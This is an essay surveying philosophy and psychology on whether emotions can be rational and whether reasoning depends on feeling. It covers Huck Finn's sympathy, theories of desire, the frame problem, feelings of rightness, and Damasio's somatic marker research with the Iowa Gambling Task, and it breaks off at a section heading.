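If an emotion can be wrong when the person's judgement is right, it might also be right when the judgement is wrong. Philosophers usually discuss this through an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He has grown up believing slaves are property, and he asks himself what Jim's owner, Miss Watson, did to deserve being robbed. When Jim says he will steal his own children if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He sets off in the canoe to report Jim and feels better at once.

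Then Jim calls after Huck that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. Two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft sure he has done wrong.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all the arguments in the episode are for turning Jim in. Sympathy gives Huck no consideration to weigh against them and only makes him unable to go through with it. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, reads Bennett as describing a victory of irrationality over reason, even if it was good that sympathy won. By the standard of logical rationality, Huck fails, since he believes he ought to report Jim and doesn't.

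But in feeling sympathy, Huck may have been responding to a reason he couldn't state. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that by living and talking with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself, though he has never drawn that conclusion, and that this is why he is reluctant to betray him. If Arpaly is right, Huck's sympathy reflects something important that he would ignore if he followed his principles. The philosopher James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues against Montmarquet that Huck could deserve praise without this belief.

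Whether Huck's feeling responded to a reason or merely happened to lead him to do the right thing depends on what he would have felt in other cases. If he would have been just as reluctant to hand over a murderer who had flattered him, his sympathy was a response to flattery. Twain makes it hard to be certain, because Huck's resolve fails just after Jim has praised him.

Huck and the nervous flyer each have a feeling that persists despite what they sincerely believe. So someone whose feelings conflict with her judgement can't assume that the feelings are at fault. The flyer can consult accident figures. Huck could have asked how one person can own another, but, as Bennett says, it never occurs to him to question the principle. He decides instead that morality is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes handiest.

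Bennett accepts that people should sometimes act against their feelings. A mother whose sick baby screams at the sight of the doctor may feel that she can't hand him over, but she should. Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who told a group of SS generals that it was to their glory to have carried out mass murder and remained "decent fellows". On Bennett's reading, Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims and took pride in overriding it. Himmler's doctor attributed his nausea and stomach convulsions to this conflict. A bad principle can lead people to see the feeling that might correct it as a weakness.

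Bennett recommends letting sympathies put pressure on principles without giving sympathies a "blank cheque". The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, was an enthusiastic soldier when he went to the First World War, but what he saw and felt there made him reject the old saying that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Principles, in turn, help people behave decently when they feel little for anyone. Bennett's advice doesn't settle which to trust in a particular conflict. That depends on what the feeling is responding to and whether the principle leaves that out.

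### Can a desire be mistaken?

The same argument is harder to make for desire, because thirst doesn't obviously present anything as true, though some philosophers think it does. In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), Graham Oddie argues that to want something is for it to seem good. On this view, when Ruth wanted a cottage by the sea, living there seemed good to her. Something can seem good to a person who knows it isn't, much as a straight stick half under water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight. That would explain why a smoker who no longer believes smoking is good in any way still wants a cigarette. It also means that a desire is mistaken when the thing desired seems good but isn't.

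It might still not be irrational, any more than it is irrational for the stick to look bent. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, draw that conclusion about basic desires, which are desires for something wanted for no further reason. They think that having a basic desire is feeling attracted to something or averse to its absence, or being disposed to feel this way. Their argument begins with Quinn's man who turns on radios and sees nothing good in it:

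1. People have a reason to do something only if it would be reasonable for them to believe, on reflection, that they have one.
2. The radio man could reflect for as long as he liked without finding anything to be said for turning on radios. He would discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and the discovery wouldn't recommend doing it.
3. Someone who feels attracted to a thing can tell by reflection that she does, and the feeling presents the thing in a good light. So felt attraction can give her a reason.
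4. Basic desires give people reasons without needing support from other reasons, and only felt attractions and aversions, or dispositions to have them, can do that.

On this account, a man with a sudden urge to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though the certainty of being sick far outweighs that reason. The feeling needn't be present when the person acts. A woman who can't stand tomatoes can reasonably skip them at the salad bar while deep in conversation, because she would feel disgusted if she thought about eating them.

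Smithies and Weiss compare basic desires to perceptions, which give people reasons for belief but are not themselves rational or irrational. On their view, wanting two incompatible things isn't irrational, though intending both would be. A desire to avoid someone because of paranoid beliefs about him gives no reason to avoid him, but that desire isn't basic. They therefore give feeling a large role in practical reason, but deny that the desires most important to practical reason can be rational or irrational. Their view also implies that Parfit's man, who isn't averse to agony on a future Tuesday, has no irrational desire.

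The opposing view is that desire is only a disposition to act. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined wanting something as being disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Philosophers who hold this view often add that beliefs are meant to fit the world, while desires lead us to change the world to fit them. If Ruth believes that there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, her belief is wrong. If she wants milk to be there and there isn't any, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she can satisfy it by buying some.

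Smithies and Weiss answer with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined a madman to whom pain feels as awful as it does to anyone else, but who has no inclination to avoid it. Smithies and Weiss change the case so that he pursues pain while still dreading it. They think he wants the pain to stop and has a good reason to stop it, but never acts on that reason.

A defender of the dispositional view can agree that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, and conclude that some desires give no reasons. Smithies and Weiss reject that conclusion because they think that giving reasons is part of what people ordinarily mean by desire. That is open to doubt, since people speak naturally of pointless desires. But their main point is that a felt attraction can count in favour of an action in a way that a bare tendency does not, and this doesn't depend on what people mean by "desire".

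Smithies and Weiss say that feeling drawn to something is a reason to believe it has some value. How strong a reason it is depends on whether attraction is a good guide. They also mention people who look forward to retirement but would find it boring, as Ruth found her fortnight by the sea. People trust their eyes partly because they can check what they see by touching and measuring it. It is less clear how they could check whether something that attracts them is good.

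### What a Humean can say

A follower of Hume can accept that Ruth's fear of the pug doesn't fit. He can say that something is dangerous if it threatens what a person cares about, and that the pug can't hurt Ruth or her niece. On this account, her fear can be mistaken even if there are no values apart from what she cares about.

D'Arms and Jacobson notice that "danger" can mean two things. It can mean the kind of risk an insurer calculates, such as the chance that someone who takes up a hobby will get hooked on it, or it can mean being worth fearing. Two people can agree on that chance and still disagree about whether getting hooked is worth fearing, and the hobby's devotees will probably see it differently from everyone else.

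D'Arms and Jacobson are sympathetic to a theory in Hume's tradition. They hold that basic emotions such as fear and shame come first, and that people developed words like "fearsome" and "shameful" to regulate them. Foot objected to Hume that we can't explain what is shameful by appeal to shame if shame already contains the thought that something is shameful. Her objection fails if shame contains no such thought. On this theory, people can argue about whether an emotion fits and can be right about it, so the assessment claim may be true even if Hume is right that values depend on human feeling.

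Huck's case also fits his view, since he traces morality to feeling and can accept that a boy's sympathy was better than his principles. He would say it was better because people who consider the case calmly approve of it. Smithies and Weiss can say that Huck's sympathy gave him a good reason to help Jim, whatever anyone else approves of. Others would say that the reason was Jim himself and what slavery would do to him, and that sympathy enabled Huck to see it.

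Deciding between these accounts requires knowing whether feelings detect value or create it. Agreement among calm, well-informed people from very different backgrounds would be some evidence that feelings detect value, but people might agree because they evolved alike. The psychologist Martin Seligman and the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse found that the most common phobias are of things that threatened our ancestors, such as snakes, insects and heights. Fear of snakes became common because snakes were dangerous, but natural selection could have made sympathy common just because it helped people leave descendants, whether or not it also helped them recognize what is good.

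If feelings changed mostly in one direction as people learned more, that would be better evidence that feelings can be rational. Owen's view of war changed as he saw more of it, and Huck's feeling for Jim grew as he got to know him. It is hard to find stories of people who came to favour slavery after living among the enslaved as equals. A Humean will say that getting to know people increases sympathy, and that we call the result an improvement because we feel sympathy too.

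A colour-blind man can find out that he is missing something by putting hidden labels on red and green socks that look alike to him, then watching one stranger after another sort them the same way. The poisoner can also discover that other people are horrified by what delights him. But they would be if they merely shared a feeling that he lacks, and nobody has described a test that would show him there is more to it. Those who think he is mistaken may answer that demanding such a test asks too much, since Achilles had no test that the Tortoise was bound to accept either.

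## Does reasoning about facts depend on feeling?

A thirsty man's reasoning about how to get a drink starts from his thirst. It is less obvious that a doctor making a diagnosis, or a mathematician checking a proof, needs to want or feel anything. Whether the evidence supports a diagnosis doesn't depend on the doctor's mood. But she has to choose which facts to think about, which conclusions to draw from them and when to stop, and logic does not determine those choices.

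### Too many valid conclusions

Suppose a doctor wants to know why Ruth's mother has fallen twice. The doctor knows that everyone who takes a certain pill gets low blood pressure on standing up, and that Ruth's mother takes it. It follows that Ruth's mother gets low blood pressure on standing up, which might explain the falls. It also follows that either she gets low blood pressure on standing up or Paris is in Spain, because an "or" statement is true if either half is. The doctor could replace the half about Paris with any other sentence, so her two premises have endlessly many valid conclusions. She could keep deriving them without making a mistake or getting any closer to an explanation.

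She could try to draw only the conclusions that bear on her question, but she has to know which ones do. The colour of her patient's slippers probably doesn't matter, unless they are the same colour as the stairs. In *Why Think?* (2007), quoted in Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Ronald de Sousa calls this demand paradoxical, because it seems that people would have to examine everything to find out what they were entitled to ignore.

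The American philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first model pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but doesn't work out that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second model that deduces the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is still deducing other consequences, when the bomb goes off. They teach a third model to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

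AI researchers ran into a narrower version of this difficulty, the frame problem, in the 1960s. Their programs reasoned by logic, so the researchers had to state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that dialling a phone number does not alter the number. Seager says they have since solved this technical problem by having programs assume that things stay the same unless something acts on them directly. But the assumption only helps someone who already knows which properties to keep track of. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so plugging in the fridge turned every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. This change is obviously not worth recording, but it is hard to state a general rule that explains why.

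### Emotion as a way of ignoring things

De Sousa's solution is that emotions control what stands out to a person. When the dog came growling out of the gateway, Ruth looked at its teeth, the open gate and her niece. The price of dog food never crossed her mind, so she didn't have to reject it as irrelevant. De Sousa compares this with vision, which uses only a small part of what a person knows. That is why the two lines in the illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. He thinks an emotion temporarily narrows a person's thinking in a similar way, and so limits the conclusions she considers.

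Seager thinks this also explains some spectacular failures. A man who cleaned petrol tankers had begun filling one with water to drive out the flammable vapour. An hour later it was too dark inside to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. It is easy to infer that nobody should light a flame in a tank that may be full of vapour, but he didn't make the inference, and a little fear might have prompted him to. Stories like this illustrate de Sousa's theory but don't test it, because the theory can explain the man's mistake as easily as it could have explained his getting it right. An emotion that uses only part of what a person knows will sometimes miss what matters.

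Seager adds that emotions present values to us, such as danger. A red warning light can terrify a pilot, though nobody is born afraid of red lights. Seager thinks the pilot experiences the light as dangerous much as he experiences it as red, and that neither experience closely resembles the physical facts behind it. The facts behind the danger are what the psychologist J. J. Gibson called affordances, the good or bad things that surroundings offer an animal. Seager suspects that animals perceived values first, and began to notice neutral features because these were useful signs of food or harm.

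If he is right, even someone who only wants to know the facts is using abilities that developed to serve an animal's needs. But this would not show that the abilities still depend on those needs, just as accountants don't need sheep even if people first learned to count by counting them.

Seager admits it is a big assumption that emotions direct attention to what is really relevant, and that nobody can yet explain how the brain does this. The pilot's fear draws his attention to the right light because his training connected that light with danger. So something had to identify the light as relevant before he could learn to fear it.

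### Simon's interruptions

Herbert Simon had described a related role for emotion in "Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition" (1967). The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected that computer programs pursue a single goal without feeling, whereas people have many motives at once. Simon replied by describing a system that has several goals and limited time but works on one thing at a time.

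Such a system needs rules for when to stop. In Simon's model, it stops working on a goal when it has achieved the goal, done well enough, run out of time, or tried all the methods it has and failed. He called the last two impatience and discouragement. The system also has to be able to drop a goal when something more urgent comes up, so a second process monitors for this in the background and interrupts the first. Simon identified emotion with these interruptions and the bodily arousal that accompanies them.

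A doctor reading test results will stop if a patient collapses in the corridor. Surprise can also interrupt someone whose only aim is to find something out. In 1928 Alexander Fleming was looking through old dishes of bacteria when he noticed that the bacteria around a patch of mould had dissolved. He stopped to find out why, and discovered penicillin.

Simon gave a good reason to think that any reasoner with several goals and limited time needs interruptions. He did not show that these interruptions must be felt, nor did he want to, since he was defending computer models of thought.

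### The sense that an answer is right

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, connected feeling with thought more directly in "The Sentiment of Rationality" (1879). He argued that philosophers recognise a rational view of the world by the ease and rest they feel, and by their relief if they were puzzled before. He compared thinking with breathing. People hardly notice breathing freely but are distressed at once if something stops them, and they likewise feel little when their thoughts run smoothly but feel uncomfortable when they get stuck.

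Psyche's *How ‘feelings about thinking’ help us navigate our world* illustrates this with a sentence that baffles readers until they are given the word "parachute". A well-known sentence of that kind is "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Curiosity keeps many readers looking for the missing word. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues reported in 2009 that people were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but weren't sure. Curiosity may therefore help with the relevance problem by drawing people to questions they have some chance of answering.

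In *INSTINCT VS REASON* (2010), the Canadian psychologist Valerie Thompson distinguishes two parts of an intuition, the answer and how right it feels. She proposed that this feeling of rightness controls whether people go on thinking. To test this, she and her colleagues asked people to answer each problem twice. The first time, participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. The second time, they could take as long as they wanted. Answers that came quickly felt more right, and people spent less time reconsidering them.

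Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, repeated the design in two experiments, each with 40 students and 48 short arguments. One argument was that no puppies are cobras and some snakes are cobras, so some snakes are not puppies. Students said whether each conclusion followed and rated their first answer from 1 to 7.

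| | Students kept their first answer | Students changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, experiment 1 | 5.35 | 3.86 |
| Average rating, experiment 2 | 4.64 | 3.36 |
| Time spent rethinking, experiment 1 | 11.4 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| Time spent rethinking, experiment 2 | 12.2 seconds | 18.8 seconds |

Students tended to spend longer rethinking answers that felt less right. The correlation between a student's ratings and rethinking times averaged −0.44 in the first experiment and −0.42 in the second. On half the problems, Stewart and colleagues also slowed the computer mouse, which delayed the first answer by about three seconds. The delay had no detectable effect on the ratings, which suggests that they depend on how easily an answer comes to mind and not on how long it takes to give. The accuracy figures are harder to trust, because the paper lists a valid argument about puppies as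 invalid and an invalid argument about rabbits and butterflies as valid.

These are correlations, and hard problems might separately lower people's confidence and lengthen their thinking. The preprint *What makes us think it through* describes four experiments that address this, with about 1,200 people in all. The experimenters gave participants manipulated feedback on their performance. Those who got negative feedback became less confident, took longer and, when they could answer twice, were more likely to change their first answer. This is good evidence that lowering people's confidence makes them think more. But someone who hears that she is doing badly also has a good reason to check her work, whatever she feels.

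Feelings also seem to affect when people give up. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, report that people working on a problem hold out at first for an answer they are confident in, but accept answers they are less and less sure of as time passes. Their confidence in the final answer can be as low as 20 per cent, even when they could have said they didn't know. This drop in standards looks much like the impatience Simon describes.

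### Is it a feeling or an estimate?

Ackerman and Thompson compare the processes that monitor reasoning with a thermostat, which registers the temperature and can turn the heating on or off. A thermostat does this without feeling anything. The table could have looked the same if the students' brains had simply estimated the chance that each answer was right and kept working when the estimate was low. The ratings don't show whether a feeling was involved, because Stewart and colleagues asked students how likely they thought it was that their first answer was correct.

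Some psychologists think this overlooks the most important part. Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning* that the feelings of rightness and error that set off harder thinking are emotional, and that theories of reasoning should treat them as such. Petrova (2026), in *Why thinking hard feels bad*, describes two experiments that tested the idea. The experiments used arguments such as "All primates have legs, and humans have legs, so humans are primates." The conclusion is true but does not follow, since birds have legs too. Participants rated how blocked and confused they felt, and how unpleasant they found the thinking.

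Arguments like this one, where logic and common knowledge conflict, produced more doubt. In the second experiment, people had less than three seconds to give a first answer, then unlimited time to give a second. The more doubt they reported, the longer they thought and the more often they changed their minds. People with mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep their original answer, apparently looking for ways to justify it.

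People in these experiments did rate their feelings, but feeling blocked or confused is close to judging that one is stuck, so the ratings still combine an emotion with a judgment. Petrova adds that the researchers relied on self-reports and used only one kind of puzzle. A better test would make doubt more or less unpleasant without changing how likely people think they are to be wrong.

Discomfort explains at most part of why people correct their errors. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford argue in *Rationally Irrational* that people who notice an error weigh the effort of correcting it against the reward and their chance of success. In their five experiments, people corrected themselves more often for a reward and less often when correcting had a cost. A student who feels awful about an answer may still leave it unchanged if the exam is nearly over.

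The causal claim is reasonable even when people aren't deciding what to do, because doubt probably makes them check their reasoning. The relevance problem adds little further support. A reasoner needs some way to select what to think about, but a process that involves no feeling might do this. Language models, for example, often pick out what matters in a question, and they may feel nothing.

### What makes an inference valid

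Ackerman and Thompson report that quick answers feel right whether or not they are. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents. Most people's first, quick answer is ten cents, but that would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

It is unclear whether feelings are a reliable guide to logic. In 2016 psychologists found that people liked the conclusions of valid arguments more than those of invalid ones, which suggests that they could sense validity. But *Are logical intuitions only make believe* points out a flaw in the materials. All the invalid conclusions also contradicted the premises, and they shared a particular pattern of wording, so people may have disliked the wording rather than the logic.

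Even if a feeling always identified valid arguments correctly, it would not be what made them valid. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess showed him formulas in dreams. Many of his results were correct, but some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong, though he had been confident of those too. Mathematicians separated the correct results from the wrong ones by looking for proofs, and whether a proof is valid does not depend on whether the reader finds it tedious or beautiful.

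James could reply that somebody still has to recognise that each step follows, and can do so only by how it strikes them. He has a point, since Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepted every premise and still did not draw the conclusion. But a feeling would not have helped, because the Tortoise could have felt that the conclusion was right and still not believed it, just as a nervous flyer can feel that a plane is dangerous without believing that it is. And if the Tortoise had drawn the conclusion because he understood the premises, he would have reasoned correctly even without that feeling.

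Wanting is harder to remove from reasoning than feeling is. The pill is relevant to why Ruth's mother fell but not to what her mother should have for lunch, so the doctor needs a question before she can tell which facts are relevant. She doesn't get that question from logic, but takes it up because she wants to know the answer, help her patient or go home on time. On the theory that wanting something is being disposed to bring it about, anyone trying to answer a question wants an answer, even if they don't care much what it is. This gives the constitutive claim some support in the case of reasoning aimed at answering a question, though wanting in this sense requires much less than James's relief or Cortial's discomfort. The claim is less convincing for conclusions people draw without trying, as when Ruth sees wet streets from the bus and realises that it has rained.

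## Do people reason better or worse without emotion?

Damage to the front of the brain can blunt a person's emotions while leaving most of their intelligence intact. Studying people with such damage is a way to test the causal claim that people need working emotions to reason well. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known case, a patient he called Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994).

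### Elliot

Elliot was in his thirties, with a family and a good job in business, when surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with brain tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but he could not manage a working day. He might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date or by size. He lost his job, went into business with a man his friends had warned him about, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, he remarried, and that marriage ended too.

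Damasio noticed that Elliot told this story without any distress. When researchers showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and drowning people, he said that such things used to move him but no longer did. Yet when they asked him how to handle awkward social situations, he thought of plenty of good options, then said he still wouldn't know which to choose.

Another patient with similar damage drove to Damasio's laboratory on an icy day. A driver ahead of him braked in a panic and slid off the road, but the patient drove calmly over the same ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and he spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio suggested the second date, he agreed at once. Feeling no alarm probably helped him on the ice, but a lack of feeling seems to have made it hard for him to choose between two dates that were about equally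 good.

### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose Ruth once hired a carer over the phone without asking for references, and the carer left Ruth's mother alone all night. The hypothesis is meant to explain how this experience affects Ruth's later choices.

1. The outcome upsets Ruth. Her stomach turns, her heart speeds up, and her brain registers these changes.
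2. Her brain links the feeling with the kind of choice that led to it. This depends on the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an area low down in the middle of the frontal lobes, which is damaged in patients like Elliot.
3. When Ruth thinks of hiring someone else over the phone, part of the feeling comes back. Her body may react again, or her brain may only simulate the reaction, through what Damasio calls an "as-if" loop.
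4. The returning feeling, or somatic marker, makes the option seem bad before she has worked out what is wrong with it, so she drops it or looks into it more carefully. A pleasant feeling can draw her towards an option in the same way.

Ruth may not notice the marker. The 2025 review *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that the hypothesis still leaves a role for thinking, so she has to compare the options that remain. De Sousa also thought that emotions limit what people consider. Damasio's theory adds the testable prediction that someone who can't form markers will often know the facts and still choose badly.

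### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot passed every laboratory test his doctors gave him. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a test that he failed, a card game that psychologists now call the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player isn't told the payoffs or when the game will end.

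| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each card | $100 | $50 |
| Payments from ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Penalties in ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Penalties are frequent and smaller in A and C, and rare and larger in B and D.

The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, preferred A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. A patient known as E.V.R., generally taken to be Elliot, and six other patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group. E.V.R. played four times over several months without improving, though five healthy people who repeated the game did.

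Players had to go by a rough sense of which decks were risky, as people usually do when choosing a business partner. Even healthy people with superior memories, who tried to keep track of the penalties aloud, couldn't work out what each deck paid on balance.

Damasio's group then measured sweating, a common sign of emotional arousal, through its effect on how well the skin conducts electricity. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) tested seven patients and twelve other people. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the researchers compared six patients with ten healthy people and stopped the game now and then to ask what the players knew. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat more when about to draw from them. The patients sweated after they won or lost,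 but not before they drew. Some of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, much as Elliot could list good options without acting on them.

### Did the players already know?

The 1997 experimenters asked players only to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often know more than they volunteer in answer to such broad questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, put the same questions to 20 students and gave 20 others a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Even at the first check, after 20 cards, most students who filled in the questionnaire could pick out a deck that had been doing well for them. Nearly all of those who were choosing well could also give estimates that would justify their choice, so an unconscious feeling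 isn't needed to explain it.

Maia and McClelland also doubted that the sweating was a warning. The bad decks had worse results but also larger swings between winning and losing. When another team changed the game so that the good decks had the larger swings, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks, which they preferred. Damasio's group suggested that sweating might express a bad feeling in the original game and a good one in the altered game. That is possible, but players would then need another signal to know which feeling they had.

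Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that their theory had never required players to be ignorant. In their theory, emotional signals help people to act on what they know, whether or not they notice the signals. They pointed out that the students in the new experiment had identified good decks more reliably than they had chosen them. This is a fair defence, and it keeps attention on the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them. But Maia and McClelland had already offered another explanation for those patients' choices. Brain damage might stop knowledge from affecting either a person's choices or their sweating, even if sweating, or the feeling behind it, has no influence on choices.

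### Reordered decks

In the original game, the bad decks look like the best ones at first. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before a $1,250 loss on the tenth card. Players therefore learn to prefer the bad decks and then have to give up that preference. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, suspected that patients with ventromedial damage had trouble only with giving it up. They reordered the cards so that the bad decks lost their early advantage, and the patients then played about as well as healthy people. In simpler tests, such patients also keep making a choice that used to earn points, even when they can say that it no longer does.

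This is hard to explain if the patients can't learn from bad outcomes at all. Bechara and colleagues answered that people need a signal to stop when a choice turns bad, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They added that many of these patients do very well on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing, and that E.V.R. scored perfectly. These results count against a general inability to change course. But if whatever stops a habit counts as a somatic marker, the hypothesis will fit almost any result, unless researchers can detect the marker in some other way. Trouble changing course might also explain why Elliot stuck with a bad business partner, but not why he spent an afternoon choosing between two ways of filing.

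### Is emotion what the patients have lost?

Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that the somatic marker hypothesis needed much stronger support, especially for the idea that signals from the body help to cause good decisions. People with severe spinal injuries receive little feedback from most of the body, but North and O'Carroll found in 2001 that they played the card game as well as anyone else. Damasio's as-if loop can explain that result, but then the body's own reaction isn't necessary. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is more critical. It describes the hypothesis as a weakened form of the theory, associated with William James, that emotional feelings are perceptions of bodily changes, and concludes that the evidence is overwhelmingly against an important role for such changes.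 Emotion could still help to cause good decisions, though, because it might guide choices without signals from the body.

A much larger and more recent analysis, *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025), combined 25 studies of 994 people with brain injuries and 1,194 without. The injured people did worse by a little over half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. They did no worse on the first 20 cards, before anyone had learned much, but fell behind later. But most of these injuries were strokes or blows to the head, and too few studies recorded exactly where the damage was to compare locations.

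The individual studies that Moore and colleagues describe had conflicting results on whether the location of brain damage matters. In one, only patients with ventromedial damage did significantly worse than healthy people. In another, strokes in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, also impaired play. In a third, 15 people with frontal damage did no worse than 30 healthy people. Moore and colleagues also note that Dunn's review relied mostly on papers from Bechara's group, which used small and sometimes overlapping samples.

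Even damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rarely removes emotion alone. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report that it can also affect how people imagine the future, think about what might have happened, recognise other people's emotions, make moral judgements and remember their own past. *The Functional Neuroanatomy of Decision-Making* adds that tumours, strokes and injuries often spread into neighbouring areas. A patient who can't picture next month clearly might choose badly even if his emotions are normal. Elliot's blunted feelings and bad decisions could also both result from losing some other ability.

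### Contradictory preferences

In the card game, players have to find a way to reach a goal. Other experiments have tested whether patients' preferences are consistent, as the axioms of decision theory require. In 2007 Fellows and Farah asked people to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, 2012) reports that those with ventromedial damage produced more circles like Ruth's, but people with frontal damage elsewhere did not. Camille and colleagues (2011) let people choose real food and found that patients with ventromedial damage were more likely to make choices that no single ranking could explain. These results suggested that people might need emotional parts of the brain to meet the logician's standard, which ignores what they feel.

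But someone whose preferences contain no circle can still choose in a circle by accident. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and B to C, but on each choice there is a probability *q* that she picks the option she likes less. She chooses in a circle if she slips only when choosing between A and C, or if she slips on both of the other choices and not on that one. The chance of a circle is therefore:

*q*(1 − *q*)² + *q*²(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − *q*)

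Suppose someone has fixed preferences among three options and chooses between them in pairs. If she slips one time in ten, she will choose in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) 9 per cent of the time. If she slips one time in five, the figure rises to 16 per cent. So patients who choose in circles more often might only be choosing less steadily.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had people make repeated choices among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles to test whether patients with this damage have contradictory preferences or only variable ones. The patients varied more from one choice to the next than other people did, but their choices fitted a consistent ranking. This is better evidence than the earlier studies, which could not separate the two explanations. The patients will still end up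 with the thing they like less more often, because their choices vary more.

According to a 2023 review, *Economic and social values in the brain*, the inconsistencies are small when researchers find any, and the patients still make decisions readily. If so, Elliot's prolonged deliberation is not typical of people with this kind of damage.

People with a form of frontotemporal dementia, which shrinks the front of the brain and blunts emotion, seem to choose more consistently than healthy people. The 2014 study *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* found that these patients did not make the inconsistent pair of choices that Savage made. This is likely because they did not anticipate regret. The same patients took risks in another task, where regret might have made them more careful. If expecting regret leads people to break the axioms, people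 who don't expect it can satisfy the axioms without reasoning any better about their lives.

### When feeling less pays

Baba Shiv and colleagues, who included Bechara and Damasio, designed a game in 2005 in which fear would cost people money. Each player received $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. The player lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so players who cared only about money should have bet every time.

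Fifteen patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in 84 per cent of rounds and finished with an average of $25.70. Nineteen healthy people bet in 58 per cent of rounds and finished with an average of $22.80. Seven patients with damage to other brain areas played much like the healthy people. The difference was largest after a losing bet, when healthy people bet again less than half the time and the patients with damage to emotion areas bet again about 85 per cent of the time.

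In the card game, a penalty from deck B is evidence that deck B is bad, but in the coin game, losing one toss doesn't make losing the next any more likely. Avoiding whatever just caused a loss therefore helps people in the card game and costs them money in the coin game. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotions can be useful or disruptive depending on the circumstances, and that patients without normal emotional reactions sometimes make better decisions.

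Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, found a similar advantage in 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and a rare patient with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, then decided how much to bet on it. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, though it had no bearing on their chances of winning. The patients did this less.

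The same boldness might lose money elsewhere. In *Differential effects of insular and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions on risky decision-making*, Clark, Bechara and colleagues (2008) studied bets in which players could see the odds. Patients with ventromedial damage judged the odds as accurately as other people did but bet more, whether the odds were good or bad. Shiv's patients may have been bold in the same way, but in a game where every bet happened to be worth taking. Someone who was that bold with his savings could easily go bankrupt, as Elliot did.

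### Moods and birds

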